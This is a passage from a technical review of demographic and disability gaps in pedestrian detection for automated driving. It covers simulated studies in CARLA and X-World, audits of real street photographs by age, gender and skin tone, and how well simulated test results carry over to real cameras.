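Two years later, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila returned to the same images in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) to test whether the weakest assets were themselves hard to recognise or had just appeared in difficult places. A counterfactual is a "what if" comparison, such as how well the network would have done had a different person stood in the same spot. Rendering every such scene again would have taken too much computing time, so they looked for close matches among the existing images.

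They described each pedestrian with five numbers: distance from the car, share of the body in view, number of visible pixels, area of the bounding box and horizontal position in the image. They rescaled each number to run from 0 to 1. To compare two assets, they matched each appearance of the rarer one to the most similar appearance of the other and discarded pairs that were too different. The matched gap is the average difference in score across the remaining pairs.

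The table compares the two weakest assets, 9 and 23, with the four strongest. A positive number means the strong asset had the higher IoU.

| Strong asset | Gap to asset 9, unmatched | Gap to asset 9, matched | Gap to asset 23, unmatched | Gap to asset 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
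| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Asset 9's weakness almost disappeared. The asset had often appeared in situations where the strong assets also scored badly. For example, asset 4 had an average IoU of 0.41 in appearances that resembled those of asset 9, and 0.60 in its other appearances. Asset 9 was also about as common in training as assets 4 and 24, so the team concludes that adding more images of it would not fix the weakness.

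The network's weakness on asset 23 remained after the matching and grew slightly. Asset 23 had appeared only half as often as asset 26, which fits the idea that rare figures are detected less well. The team suggests that more images of it might help, but they didn't retrain the network to test this. Asset 8 is evidence against rarity as a general explanation, since it scored far better than asset 9 with much less data.

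None of the five numbers used for matching describes clothing or contrast with the background, so asset 23 may wear something that is hard to see. The match on size may also be loose. The analysis includes boxes of up to 100,000 pixels, and if the largest is near that limit, an adult's box of 7,200 pixels and a child's of 1,800 differ by only about 0.05 on the rescaled measure. The team accepted pairs up to 0.2 apart, so a child could match an adult at the same distance, and size could still account for part of the remaining gap.

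More seriously for pedestrian safety, the analysis leaves out everyone with an IoU of zero, meaning the people the network missed altogether. These gaps therefore wouldn't show whether it missed one asset more often than another. The scores also come from the training images, so they measure how well the network learned those images, not how it would do on new ones.

### Wheelchairs and canes with thousands of examples

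All 26 assets in these experiments walked unaided. In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues built 28 models of wheelchairs and canes that can be attached to any CARLA pedestrian, and adjusted the figures' movements to match. Cane users, for instance, sweep the cane from side to side or tap it. The dataset has 72,000 images from five towns, taken from a car and from the pavement. Of its 224,951 pedestrians, 18,803 (about 8%) use wheelchairs and 25,575 (about 11%) use canes. The share of wheelchair users is far larger than in real driving footage.

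Mask R-CNN finds and outlines each object separately, so its results are closer to a detector's than those of DeepLabv3+. The team measured the AP of a COCO-trained version on simulated pedestrians, on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 30.2 for people without mobility aids, 36.0 for cane users and 8.9 for wheelchair users. After further training on X-World images, the scores rose to 62.8, 47.4 and 31.3, respectively.

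Wheelchair users still had by far the lowest score after the network had trained on many of them. Their AP more than tripled, but the other groups' scores rose too, presumably because the network had also adapted to CARLA's graphics. The team would have needed a second network, trained on the same simulated streets without wheelchair users, to isolate the effect of the mix, and they don't report one.

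AP also puts a small group at a disadvantage in this comparison. The network had a single category for all people, so all its false alarms counted against each group. Suppose it raises 1,000 false alarms and finds 9,000 people without aids and 900 wheelchair users. Precision is then 90% for the large group and 47% for the small one, even if the network finds the same share of both. Part of the gap may therefore come from the wheelchair users' small share of the test images rather than from training.

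The team then trained Mask R-CNN to tell the groups apart and to outline mobility aids as separate objects, so each false alarm belongs to a specific category. They tested it in new towns, then added weather or mobility aids that were not in the training data.

| Simulated test | People without aids | Cane users | Wheelchair users | Wheelchairs | Canes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New towns | 63.8 | 54.8 | 38.0 | 33.2 | 0.6 |
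| New towns and weather | 65.5 | 55.1 | 37.3 | 33.9 | 0.1 |
| New towns and aids | 64.7 | 54.1 | 26.0 | 20.9 | 0.9 |
| New towns, weather and aids | 66.1 | 51.8 | 30.0 | 23.5 | 0.5 |

New weather made little difference, but new wheelchair designs cut the AP for wheelchair users from 38.0 to 26.0. This suggests that developers who include wheelchair users in the training data should also check how many wheelchair designs the data covers. However, the new designs might be harder for any network to detect, and only training a network on them could rule that out.

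The network recognised people holding canes fairly well but almost never outlined the canes correctly, despite thousands of examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor reasoning about the cane's shape and its relation to the person. The measure also penalises small errors heavily on thin objects. If a cane is three pixels wide and the predicted outline is one pixel too far to the side, the IoU is only 0.5. Mask R-CNN also draws its outlines on a coarse grid, typically 28 by 28 cells. More examples alone wouldn't fix either problem. Missing a cane matters less than missing its user if the car only has to avoid the person, but a cane is also a sign that the person may not see the car.

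The team also collected 383 real images from 80 internet videos, showing 264 wheelchair users and 209 cane users. Wheelchair users again had the lowest AP of the three pedestrian groups, whichever data the network trained on. With COCO training alone, their AP was 22.5, compared with 48.8 for people without aids. Cane users had an AP of 69.0, probably because the videos tend to show them alone in the middle of the picture. Training on simulated and real X-World images together raised the AP for wheelchair users to 30.3, but the AP for the canes themselves was still below 2.

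### Weather mixes are a different question

Marathe and Prabhu (2023), in *t-RAIN*, study a "label shift" in images for automated driving, but the labels are kinds of weather. They trained ten networks to tell rain, fog, snow and dust apart in real traffic photographs, then changed how common each kind was in the test data. The study therefore does not test whether the mix of people in the training data explains who is missed.

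When snow dominated the test, all ten networks trained on the largest training set scored between 3 and 8 percentage points higher. Scores rose because snow was the easiest weather to recognise, not because the networks had improved. The weighted-average formula predicts this rise.

The t-RAIN method adds artificial images to a small training set. The images come from the text-to-image model DALL-E 2 rather than a driving simulator. With them, average accuracy rose by 4.4 points in the fog-heavy test but fell by 0.8 points in the rain-heavy one.

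Marathe and Prabhu also ran a pedestrian detector, trained on COCO, on real and generated bad-weather images. Its AP was highest in real snow, at 82.7, and lowest in generated snow, at 22.3. They note that the generated people look unnatural, so the low score may have little to do with snow. The experiment didn't vary the mix of people or the detector's training, so it can't show whether a shortage of some group causes misses.

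### Retraining with a group left out

No published driving study appears to have retrained a detector on deliberately altered shares of children, wheelchair users or other pedestrians and measured the effect on each group, a step Gannamaneni and colleagues left open. The closest experiments concern faces. *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017) showed that researchers could use a 3D face generator to bias training data on purpose. Networks trained on real faces showed patterns similar to those of networks trained on the artificial ones.

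In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of the faces in 16,256 photographs. They trained the YOLOv5 detector to find faces, removing one group at a time from the training data while keeping the test images and the number of training images the same. They balanced the difficulty of the test images across groups. The table shows recall, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.65 and three training runs.

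| Group left out of training | Asian faces | Black faces | Indian faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.895 |
| Black | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| Indian | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.894 |

The detector found Asian and Indian faces equally well whether or not it was trained on them. Recall fell only for Black faces, by two to three percentage points, when they were left out of the training data. Black faces also had the lowest recall when they were included, so their absence explains only part of the gap.

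Removing women from the training data lowered recall for women from 0.760 to 0.745, and removing men lowered recall for men from 0.730 to 0.711. These effects are small, given that removing a whole group is the most extreme change possible. With three runs and no margins of error, some of them could be due to chance. One person assigned all the labels, which adds uncertainty.

Faces may also be an easy case, because an Asian face and a White face have the same parts in the same arrangement, while a wheelchair user has a different outline from someone on foot. If a network copes with a missing group by using features that group shares with others, leaving out wheelchair users should harm detection more than leaving out one ethnic group. Performance in X-World dropped with unfamiliar wheelchairs, which is consistent with this.

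Studies of fake-face detection disagree about how much balanced training data matters. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compares detectors of faked talking-head videos trained on balanced and imbalanced sets, each with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos, the same number of identities and the same mix of video generators. Detectors trained on the balanced sets were consistently more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups, although the imbalance was moderate, with men in 65.3% of the videos. By contrast, *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) compares detectors across 25 facial attributes and finds no strong link between an attribute's imbalance in the training data and the detectors' bias.

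The result from *FairTalking-Bench* deserves more weight because the experiment changed the mix and held the other main factors constant. Comparing finished detectors can't separate the effect of the mix from the effects of their different designs and training methods. But detecting forgery is a different task from finding a person in a street, so neither result gives a reliable estimate of how much the mix affects pedestrian detection.

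### More people or more copies?

A group's share of the training data also doesn't measure how many different people the group contains. In *VALERIE22*, Grau and Hagn (2023) trained DeepLabv3+ on successive parts of two synthetic street datasets, VALERIE22 and SynPeDS, and tested it on Cityscapes, which contains real photographs of European streets. The network generally recognised people better when its training data contained more distinct person assets. With all of VALERIE22, it came within one percentage point of a network trained on Cityscapes.

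Grau and Hagn also compared overall scores, which cover people, roads, cars and everything else, with the number of training images. Training on VALERIE22 gave higher scores than training on SynPeDS, with far fewer images. One addition to SynPeDS lowered the score, and the team had earlier found that the placement of its pedestrians was unbalanced. They conclude that repeatedly rendering the same assets is not a workable way to improve performance on real streets.

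The experiment doesn't isolate the number of assets, because later parts of the datasets also had different street layouts and other new content. But the result fits the 2021 finding that an asset's score depended little on how many copies of it the network had seen. A training set in which 10% of the pedestrians are children could contain six child assets or six hundred. A developer who reports only the percentage leaves out the number of assets, which may matter more.

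## Do photographs of real streets show the same differences?

In both street photographs and simulations, detectors miss children more often than adults and, in daylight, detect men and women about equally well. The evidence on skin tone is contradictory. Most of the evidence comes from three audits of photographs, none of which compares wheelchair users with people on foot.

### Children

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled the people in INRIA's test photographs as male or female and as child or adult. Brandão then used the public results of 33 detection methods on these photographs to sort the misses by group. When scoring a method on children, the program counted neither detections nor misses of adults. The comparison covered people near the camera with little or nothing in front of them.

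Children had a higher miss rate than adults with 27 of the 33 methods, including all of the 24 best. The difference averaged four percentage points across all methods and seven across the best 24. Women's miss rate was one percentage point higher than men's, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27, compared with 0.043 for age).

Only about 41 of the 589 people (7%) were children. Each missed child therefore adds about 2.4 points to the children's miss rate, and the average gap amounts to fewer than two children. The p-value doesn't reflect how few children there were, because Brandão treated the methods as the sample, and all of them ran on the same photographs. A few children in awkward positions could have worsened every method's score. The photographs also weren't taken from a car.

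PCN, the most accurate method, had one of the widest gaps in detection between children and adults, but it found more children than the second most accurate method. A developer who chose a detector only by the size of this gap might have rejected PCN.

Li and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 images taken from cars, which included many more children. The images came from CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, which show European cities, and from BDD100K. Two annotators labelled the age of 20,115 people and the gender of 16,070, and a third person settled disagreements. The annotators skipped anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, which probably helps explain why they agreed so well. A person counted as detected if the IoU was at least 0.5. The table shows miss rates in per cent, with skin tone measured only on BDD100K.

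| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64 | 42.47 | 5.21 | 3.80 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36 | 44.33 | 8.33 | 4.44 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24 | 26.06 | 5.91 | 3.30 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12 | 26.57 | 5.21 | 3.04 |
| ALFNet | 36.62 | 53.47 | 42.55 | 43.98 |
| CSP | 37.74 | 50.42 | 61.38 | 64.77 |
| MGAN | 33.58 | 46.53 | 52.94 | 54.88 |
| PRNet | 44.69 | 61.25 | 59.65 | 59.44 |
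| Average | 23.75 | 43.89 | 30.15 | 29.71 |

The first four are general object detectors and the last four specialise in pedestrians. All eight missed children significantly more often than adults, by 20.14 percentage points on average. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed children five times as often as adults.

The overall gap is smaller than both the daytime gap of 22.45 points and the night-time gap of 25.48. Detectors do worse at night, and the averages imply that about 26% of the adults and 12% of the children appeared in night images. Darkness therefore raised the adults' overall miss rate more, which narrowed the gap. If the children had appeared at night as often as the adults, the gap would have been about 23 points.

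Li and colleagues suspect that children's small size causes the gap, and show that children and undetected people both tend to have small boxes. But they don't compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so their results don't show how much of the gap would remain if they did.

The real-street results in rain give little support to the simulated finding that bad weather narrows the gap. The gap was 21.57 points in rain and 21.28 in dry weather. Three of the pedestrian detectors no longer had a statistically significant gap in rain, but every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the test included only about 20 children. With so few, even a large gap can fail a significance test. Rain also differs from the fog in the simulations.

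### The same children with fewer adults

Because the dataset had so few children, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with all 591 children and a random 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the adults. The gap hardly changed, staying between 20.7 and 20.9 points for Faster R-CNN. They conclude that the finding holds even when the dataset's demographic composition changes greatly.

The weighted-average formula predicts a stable gap, because removing adults at random changes only the proportions of adults and children in the test set. With the average miss rates in the table, keeping 20% of the adults raises the children's share from 3% to 13% and the overall miss rate from 24.3% to 26.4%.

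The test shows that the result doesn't depend on having thousands of adults, but the uncertainty comes mostly from the small number of children. The test also doesn't show the effects of training, because the team didn't retrain any detector.

### Women at night

On average, the eight detectors missed 21.52% of women and 20.32% of men, which was not a significant difference. By day the rates were almost identical, at 17.32% and 17.24%. At night they were 36.57% for women and 33.20% for men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

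Li and colleagues don't establish why. Women are shorter on average, but height could explain a difference between day and night only if it matters more in the dark. Clothing and where people walk at night are other possible reasons. Pathiraja and colleagues found little effect of gender in their CARLA runs, but they varied the fog rather than the time of day, so their finding doesn't contradict this result. Rendering the same men and women at noon and at midnight would test the result directly.

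### Skin tone

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) compared detection of people with lighter and darker skin in BDD100K. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how easily skin burns, and grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker. Even the same annotator labelled small figures inconsistently, so they kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin in the validation images.

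Eight detectors trained on COCO had an average AP of 67.1 for people with lighter skin and 55.9 for people with darker skin when a box needed an IoU of at least 0.75 to count. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the averages were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin, which is a much less serious fault than missing them.

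Some of the inaccuracy may come from the labels. COCO's person boxes generally leave out umbrellas and suitcases, while BDD100K's often include them. A detector trained on COCO can mark a person with a suitcase as it learned to and still fall short of 0.75 overlap with the BDD100K box, so it would score worse on a group that carried more luggage. For one version of Faster R-CNN, the gap was 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

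When Wilson and colleagues left out everyone who was partly hidden, both scores at the strict threshold rose, to 74.6 for lighter skin and 62.1 for darker skin, and the gap remained. In daylight, a detector trained on BDD100K scored 63.9 for lighter skin and 58.4 for darker skin. At night it scored higher for darker skin, at 53.2 compared with 41.7 for lighter skin, but only 15 people in the night images had darker skin. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the study as evidence of 2.8% lower precision for darker skin in low light, but the 2.8-point gap in the study is for day and night together.

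The sample is too small to answer the question. The team calculated that the AP for darker skin could be off by 17 points, which is more than the gap. To confirm a gap of five points, they would need about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin.

The team then ran the COCO-trained detectors on BDD100K's training images, which those detectors had never seen. These images contain 2,724 people with lighter skin and 789 with darker skin. The gap disappeared, with scores of 62.0 and 62.2 at the strict threshold, but a gap of 3.5 points returned when the team removed partly hidden people. About 32% of the lighter-skinned people were partly hidden, compared with 28% of the darker-skinned, so occlusion may have masked a small difference. The 3.5-point gap is a better estimate than the 11-point gap from the validation images because it comes from far more people.

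Giving darker-skinned people three times the weight in training raised their score from 53.5 to 58.3, but the score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4. The gap shrank by only about one point, so the smaller group's low weight in training doesn't seem to be the main cause.

Li and colleagues report almost equal miss rates for people with lighter and darker skin, and three of their general detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often. Their skin-tone labels number exactly 2,724 and 789, so they are evidently the ones that Wilson and colleagues made for the training images. On those images, Wilson and colleagues' AP at an IoU of 0.5 was also higher for darker skin, at 93.2 compared with 90.7. The studies appear to disagree mainly because Wilson and colleagues' best-known result comes from the small validation set and the strict threshold. They don't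 count as two independent tests, because they evidently share the same labels.

### How people stand and what hides them

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* removed all occluded people, a crude way to control for occlusion. *ICON²* (2023) argues that fairness research on driving scenes has lacked a consistent method for separating the effect of, for example, skin tone from the effects of crowds and occlusion. Separating them requires knowing how much each confounder affects detection.

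Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how pose and occlusion affected the detection of 194,909 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities. They set the confidence threshold at 0.25 and averaged the results of eight detectors. A hidden joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

Pose had smaller effects. Detectors missed people with straight, closed legs 6.8 points more often than people in mid-stride or with bent knees, and people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than people with bent ones. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. The side view matters because people crossing in front of a car are usually seen from the side. All these differences were in the same direction among figures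 taller than 110 pixels.

The dataset has no labels for age, gender or skin tone, so the study can't show how much of any group's disadvantage comes from pose or occlusion. But its numbers allow a rough estimate. If parked cars hid the legs of 50% of children and 30% of adults, and hidden legs raised the miss rate by 21.1 points for everyone, this would add 0.2 × 21.1, or about 4 points, to the gap in miss rates between children and adults.

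That is a fifth of the gap Li and colleagues found, and they had already excluded people who were largely hidden, so occlusion is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The estimate is crude because people with hidden legs are often in crowds, which make detection harder for other reasons.

### From one real dataset to another

Moving a detector to a different set of real photographs can raise its miss rate by more than the gap between any two of these groups. In *CityPersons* (2017), a detector trained on Caltech, a set of videos from a car in Los Angeles, missed 10.27% of pedestrians in Caltech and 46.91% in CityPersons. The increase was smaller for a detector trained on CityPersons, which missed 12.81% there and 21.18% in Caltech.

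Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian Detection*, blame training images with too little variety and detectors designed around a single dataset. Caltech has 42,782 images but only 1,273 different people, so real footage can lack variety just as a simulator with a small catalogue does. The team also trained a general detector on two large collections of images of people, gathered partly from the web. It missed 12.8% of pedestrians in CityPersons, close to the 11.2% missed by the same type of detector trained on CityPersons.

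Crowd density can differ too. In *Towards Domain Generalization in Object Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on crowded datasets and tested them on sparser ones. IterDet, a detector designed for crowds, missed 47.7% of pedestrians in CityPersons, while the general-purpose Faster R-CNN missed 22.1%.

Detectors also perform worse when they are trained on one dataset of real street photographs and tested on another. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) reports an AP of 11.1% on BDD100K for a YOLOv7 detector trained on KITTI, 56.2 points below one trained on BDD100K.

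Moving a detector to another dataset changes the camera, the streets, the labelling rules and the people at once, so a drop in performance can't be attributed to the change in population. But the drop can still distort an audit that compares groups of people. The four pedestrian detectors tested by Li and colleagues missed between 43% and 61% of the lighter-skinned people in BDD100K, even though these people appeared large in the images, while the general detectors missed 5% to 8%. The pedestrian detectors had probably been trained on CityPersons, as were the versions of three of them that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used. Half of the detectors included in the average skin-tone result therefore performed poorly on BDD100K.

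### Where photographs and simulations agree

The simulated and real results agree most clearly on children, who are harder to detect than adults in both. In CARLA, the largest gap by body size was less than half the average gap in street photographs, but Pathiraja and colleagues scored detections on a stricter scale. Real children may also stand in places where they are harder to detect, whereas the simulated groups walked through the same town. Since children are small in both, the agreement doesn't show that anything besides size makes them harder to detect.

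The IoU threshold may also explain part of the conflicting results on skin tone. Pathiraja and colleagues included strict thresholds when they found an advantage for lighter skin in the FACET photographs, and in BDD100K that advantage appears only at strict thresholds. Scoring the FACET results again at 0.5 would show whether DETR missed people with darker skin or only drew less accurate boxes around them. Clothing, carried objects and companions could also matter, and none of the audits matched people on these. CARLA can't yet resolve the conflict, because the two tests run there also gave conflicting results.

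For wheelchair users, there is hardly anything to compare. Detection was also worst for them in X-World's real images, but those weren't taken from a car. Li and colleagues left disability out of their audit because annotators can't identify it consistently in images from a car.

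## How well do simulated results carry over to real cameras?

Detectors trained on simulated images can work well on real ones, but the same detector's scores on simulated and real data can differ by ten points or more, even when the scenes match. Using simulation to compare how well a detector works on different groups of pedestrians depends on whether it misses the same groups most often in simulated and real images, which researchers have hardly checked.

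### Three separate claims

Calling a simulator realistic enough could mean any of three things. Training transfer means that a detector trained on simulated images also works on real ones. Score agreement means that a detector gets the same score on both. Order agreement means that simulated and real tests rank detectors, or groups of people, in the same order.

A simulator can rank detectors correctly even if its recall figures are wrong. For example, a simulator with dull, flat surfaces might lower every detector's recall by 20 points and still rank the best detector first. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats agreement on the order of models as the minimum requirement for a synthetic benchmark. It measures this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed.

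*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a robotics paper, also checks whether the disturbances that do the most harm in simulation do the most harm in reality. Developers need a ranking of models to choose between them, and a ranking of disturbances to find out what makes a model fail. A population test is more like ranking disturbances, because it compares how often a single detector misses people in different groups.

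Such a test can tolerate an unrealistic overall score if the differences between groups stay the same. For adults and wheelchair users, the error that matters is

error in the gap = (adult recall − wheelchair recall in simulation) − (adult recall − wheelchair recall on real streets)

Suppose a simulator test compares a detector's recall for pedestrians who use wheelchairs with its recall for those who don't. If a flaw in the lighting of the whole scene lowers recall equally for both groups, the measured difference between them stays the same, but a flaw in how the wheelchair's surface is rendered affects only one group and changes that difference.

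| Group | Recall on real streets | Recall with flawed lighting | Recall with a flawed wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wheelchair users | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Children | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The flawed wheelchair makes the detector appear to do worse on wheelchair users than on children, so a developer might spend the budget on the wrong photographs. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the test, the flaw changes overall recall by only 0.002. A developer who compared only overall scores would therefore accept the simulator with the flawed wheelchair and reject the one with the flawed lighting, even though only the simulator with the flawed lighting gives the right gaps.

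*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 rendered car interiors with three real people and ran the same image-analysis system on both versions. The results agreed 89% of the time, but the system could overlook a black seat belt in the rendered images because the belt blended in with similar colours. If this happens with dark clothes, a simulated test would exaggerate how often the system misses seat belts on people wearing them.

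### Where the gap comes from

Surfaces and light are the most visible causes of the gap between simulated and real images. In *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation*, Acuna, Philion and Fidler (2021) trained models in CARLA to map the vehicles around a car, then tested them on real recordings from nuScenes. They acknowledge that a simulator can't reproduce all materials, lighting and weather equally well, and give snow as an example. This unevenness matters when testing a change in the pedestrian population if some groups are more often seen with a particular material, such as the metal of a wheelchair or the reflective strips on a school bag.

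Much of the careful work on other causes uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to thousands of points. These studies can't show how rendered skin or clothing affects a camera detector, but they help isolate the effects of sensor noise, motion and labels.

Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, compared real lidar recordings of race cars with simulated copies. The real scanner registered an average of 219 points on the other car, and the simulated one 251. Real points also became noisier with distance. For a detector trained and tested on real data, average precision (on a scale from 0 to 100) fell from 90.4 within 33 metres to 16.3 beyond 67 metres. For one trained and tested in simulation, it fell only from 99.9 to 89.5. If a camera simulator also makes distant figures too clear, it will understate how much harder it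 is to detect children, who look small even at moderate distances.

A real car tilts as it steers and drives over uneven ground, which changes what its sensor records. In *Synth It Like KITTI*, Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025) found that other cars appeared too close to the centre of the view in the CARLA simulator. After the researchers tilted the simulated scanner at random, the cars' positions were very similar to those in KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car in Germany.

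Simulated streets can also be too tidy. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) uses simulated copies of real junctions to train detectors for roadside lidar. On one real dataset, two-thirds of the confident pedestrian boxes were on unlabelled objects such as bollards, bins, shrubs and parked bikes. The simulated junctions had none of this clutter, so the researchers added it.

Finally, simulators and people label objects differently. CARLA's box encloses the whole car, whereas human annotators tend to draw a smaller box when they can see only part of the car. Marcus and colleagues imitate the human labels by shortening each box by 0.2 metres plus a quarter of the empty space between the box and the measured points. A box with 1.6 metres of empty space becomes 0.6 metres shorter.

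A detector trained in simulation with CARLA's original boxes had an AP of 37.3 for cars in KITTI. With shortened boxes on the same scans, it reached 62.8. When Marcus and colleagues scored the 2D boxes in the camera image instead of the 3D boxes, both versions reached about 81, because the detector had learned the wrong car size from the original labels but still found the cars.

### Varying the simulated world

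Domain randomisation is meant to close the gap between simulated and real images by varying simulated scenes so much that real ones look like one more variation. The developer lists the features that shouldn't affect detection, such as clothes, backgrounds and weather, and randomises them in every scene. A detector trained on these scenes can't rely on any particular background or item of clothing.

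Video games were an early source of varied synthetic data. *Virtual to Real adaptation of Pedestrian Detectors* introduced ViPeD, a dataset of about 500,000 images from the game Grand Theft Auto V. Human annotators rarely mark people more than 30 to 40 metres away, so the team deleted the bounding boxes of all pedestrians beyond 40 metres. They trained the detector Faster R-CNN on different datasets and compared its average precision (AP) on real images. The real datasets included MOT17Det and MOT19Det, which contain videos of busy public places, and CityPersons, whose images were taken from a car.

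| Training data | MOT17Det | MOT19Det | CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 63.6 | 46.6 | 54.6 |
| Best of the other real datasets | 71.0 | 60.5 | 57.1 |
| ViPeD | 72.1 | 62.9 | 51.6 |
| ViPeD mixed with COCO photographs | 73.3 | 58.2 | 54.6 |

Training on the simulated images in ViPeD gave better results than training on any of the real datasets when the test was on videos of public places, but not when it was on images taken from a car, which matter most for driving. The ViPeD detector was also trained on COCO photographs before any simulated images, as *Virtual to Real adaptation of Pedestrian Detectors* explains, so its success doesn't show that simulated images are enough by themselves.

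*MOTSynth* (2021) varied the clothes, hair, bags and masks of the same game's 579 pedestrian models to create 9,519 different figures. The researchers filmed every scene by day and by night, in nine kinds of weather. Faster R-CNN reached an AP of 79.0 on MOT17 after training on these images and 76.7 after training on COCO. On the more crowded MOT20, the scores were 53.9 and 43.7. This network had also been pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

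*Diffusion Dataset Generation* (Farley, Zand and Greenspan, 2023) concludes that variety matters far more than the number of images. AP on MOT17 rose from 49.6 with one training video clip to 76.8 with 72, but only another 2.2 points with 576. However, extra clips add both new scenes and more images, so these figures can't separate the effect of variety from that of image count.

More recent synthetic datasets vary in how well they carry over to real images from a car. Jadon and colleagues trained detectors on four of them and tested the detectors on Cityscapes, the source of CityPersons' images. AP for people was 27.7 with VIPER, 39.8 with SHIFT, 56.4 with their own RealDriveSim and 61.6 with Synscapes. RealDriveSim had the best average over all eight object types, so choosing a dataset by its average would not give the best one for pedestrians. Detectors trained on VIPER or SHIFT scored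 zero for cyclists and other riders, probably because those datasets don't label riders separately from pedestrians.

Randomisation can also make a test more reliable, because a flaw in one jacket matters less when each simulated child appears in fifty different jackets. It doesn't help with flaws that all the versions share, such as an unnatural walk or the wrong proportions for a child.

### Adding real images

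A developer can also fine-tune the detector on real images, which means training it first on the simulated images and then on a smaller set of real ones. Some developers freeze the early layers so that the detector keeps the features it learned in simulation.

Mixed batches combine training on simulated images and fine-tuning on real ones into a single stage. The ViPeD team used two simulated images for each real one in every batch. Fine-tuning reached an AP of 89 on MOT17Det, compared with 87 for mixed batches, and both reached 80 on MOT19Det, so neither method was clearly better.

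Marcus and colleagues' best lidar detector trained only in CARLA had an AP of 64.3 for cars in KITTI, compared with 82.9 for one trained on KITTI itself. Fine-tuning it on about 400 real frames closed most of that gap, raising its AP to 81.6. When they used all the KITTI training data after CARLA, the best version reached 83.3, only 0.4 points more than training on KITTI alone.

The contribution of the simulated data is unclear without a reported result for a detector trained from scratch on the same 400 frames. *UnrealEvent* (2026) includes this comparison for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. Fine-tuning a detector trained on simulated data with 2,436 real images raised its AP from 5.9 to 35.6 for pedestrians and from 7.4 to 60.6 for vehicles. But a detector trained from scratch on the same real images did at least as well, so almost all of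 the improvement came from the real data. The researchers attribute the lower score for pedestrians partly to using a single 3D pedestrian model.

Other recent work also finds that real data is hard to replace. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) reports that event-camera detectors performed poorly when trained only on CARLA data and improved almost linearly as the share of real training data rose. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026), which uses roadside cameras, reports that fine-tuning on real images is essential for high accuracy.

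Fine-tuning and mixed batches cannot make a simulated test valid, because both change the detector. A tester who fine-tunes a supplier's detector is no longer testing the supplier's product. The real images probably also include few children and hardly any wheelchair users, so a better overall score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the detector detects people in those groups.

### Making simulated images look real

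Image translation makes simulated images more realistic and leaves the detector unchanged. Some generative models, such as Cosmos Transfer1, start from a rendered scene, and others start from a class map. Developers can use the translated images for training or testing, as long as the original labels still match them.

Farley and colleagues raised AP on real images by as much as 27.3% by adding generated pictures to MOTSynth, compared with using MOTSynth alone. They trained a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, to generate new class maps in the style of CityPersons. A detector attached to the model drew boxes around the people in the maps, and another network turned the maps into street pictures. However, their computers could handle at most 61 of MOTSynth's clips, so the baseline was weaker than the full dataset would have been. Their method also needs labelled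 real images to train the generator.

*BodyBridge* (2026) translates simulated pedestrians directly and checks whether the translation preserves their bodies. The researchers added about 900 translated frames to the KITTI images used to train a YOLO11 detector, and repeated this with nine versions of the frames that had identical boxes and differed only in appearance. The version with the most accurate poses left the detector's AP roughly unchanged, while less accurate ones lowered it by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The rank correlation between pose accuracy and benefit to the detector was 0.81.

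In some translated images, people who had faced the camera now faced away. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors miss people more often from some angles than others. If a translator turned children around more often than adults, it could change the measured detection gap between the two groups, even while making every image look more realistic.

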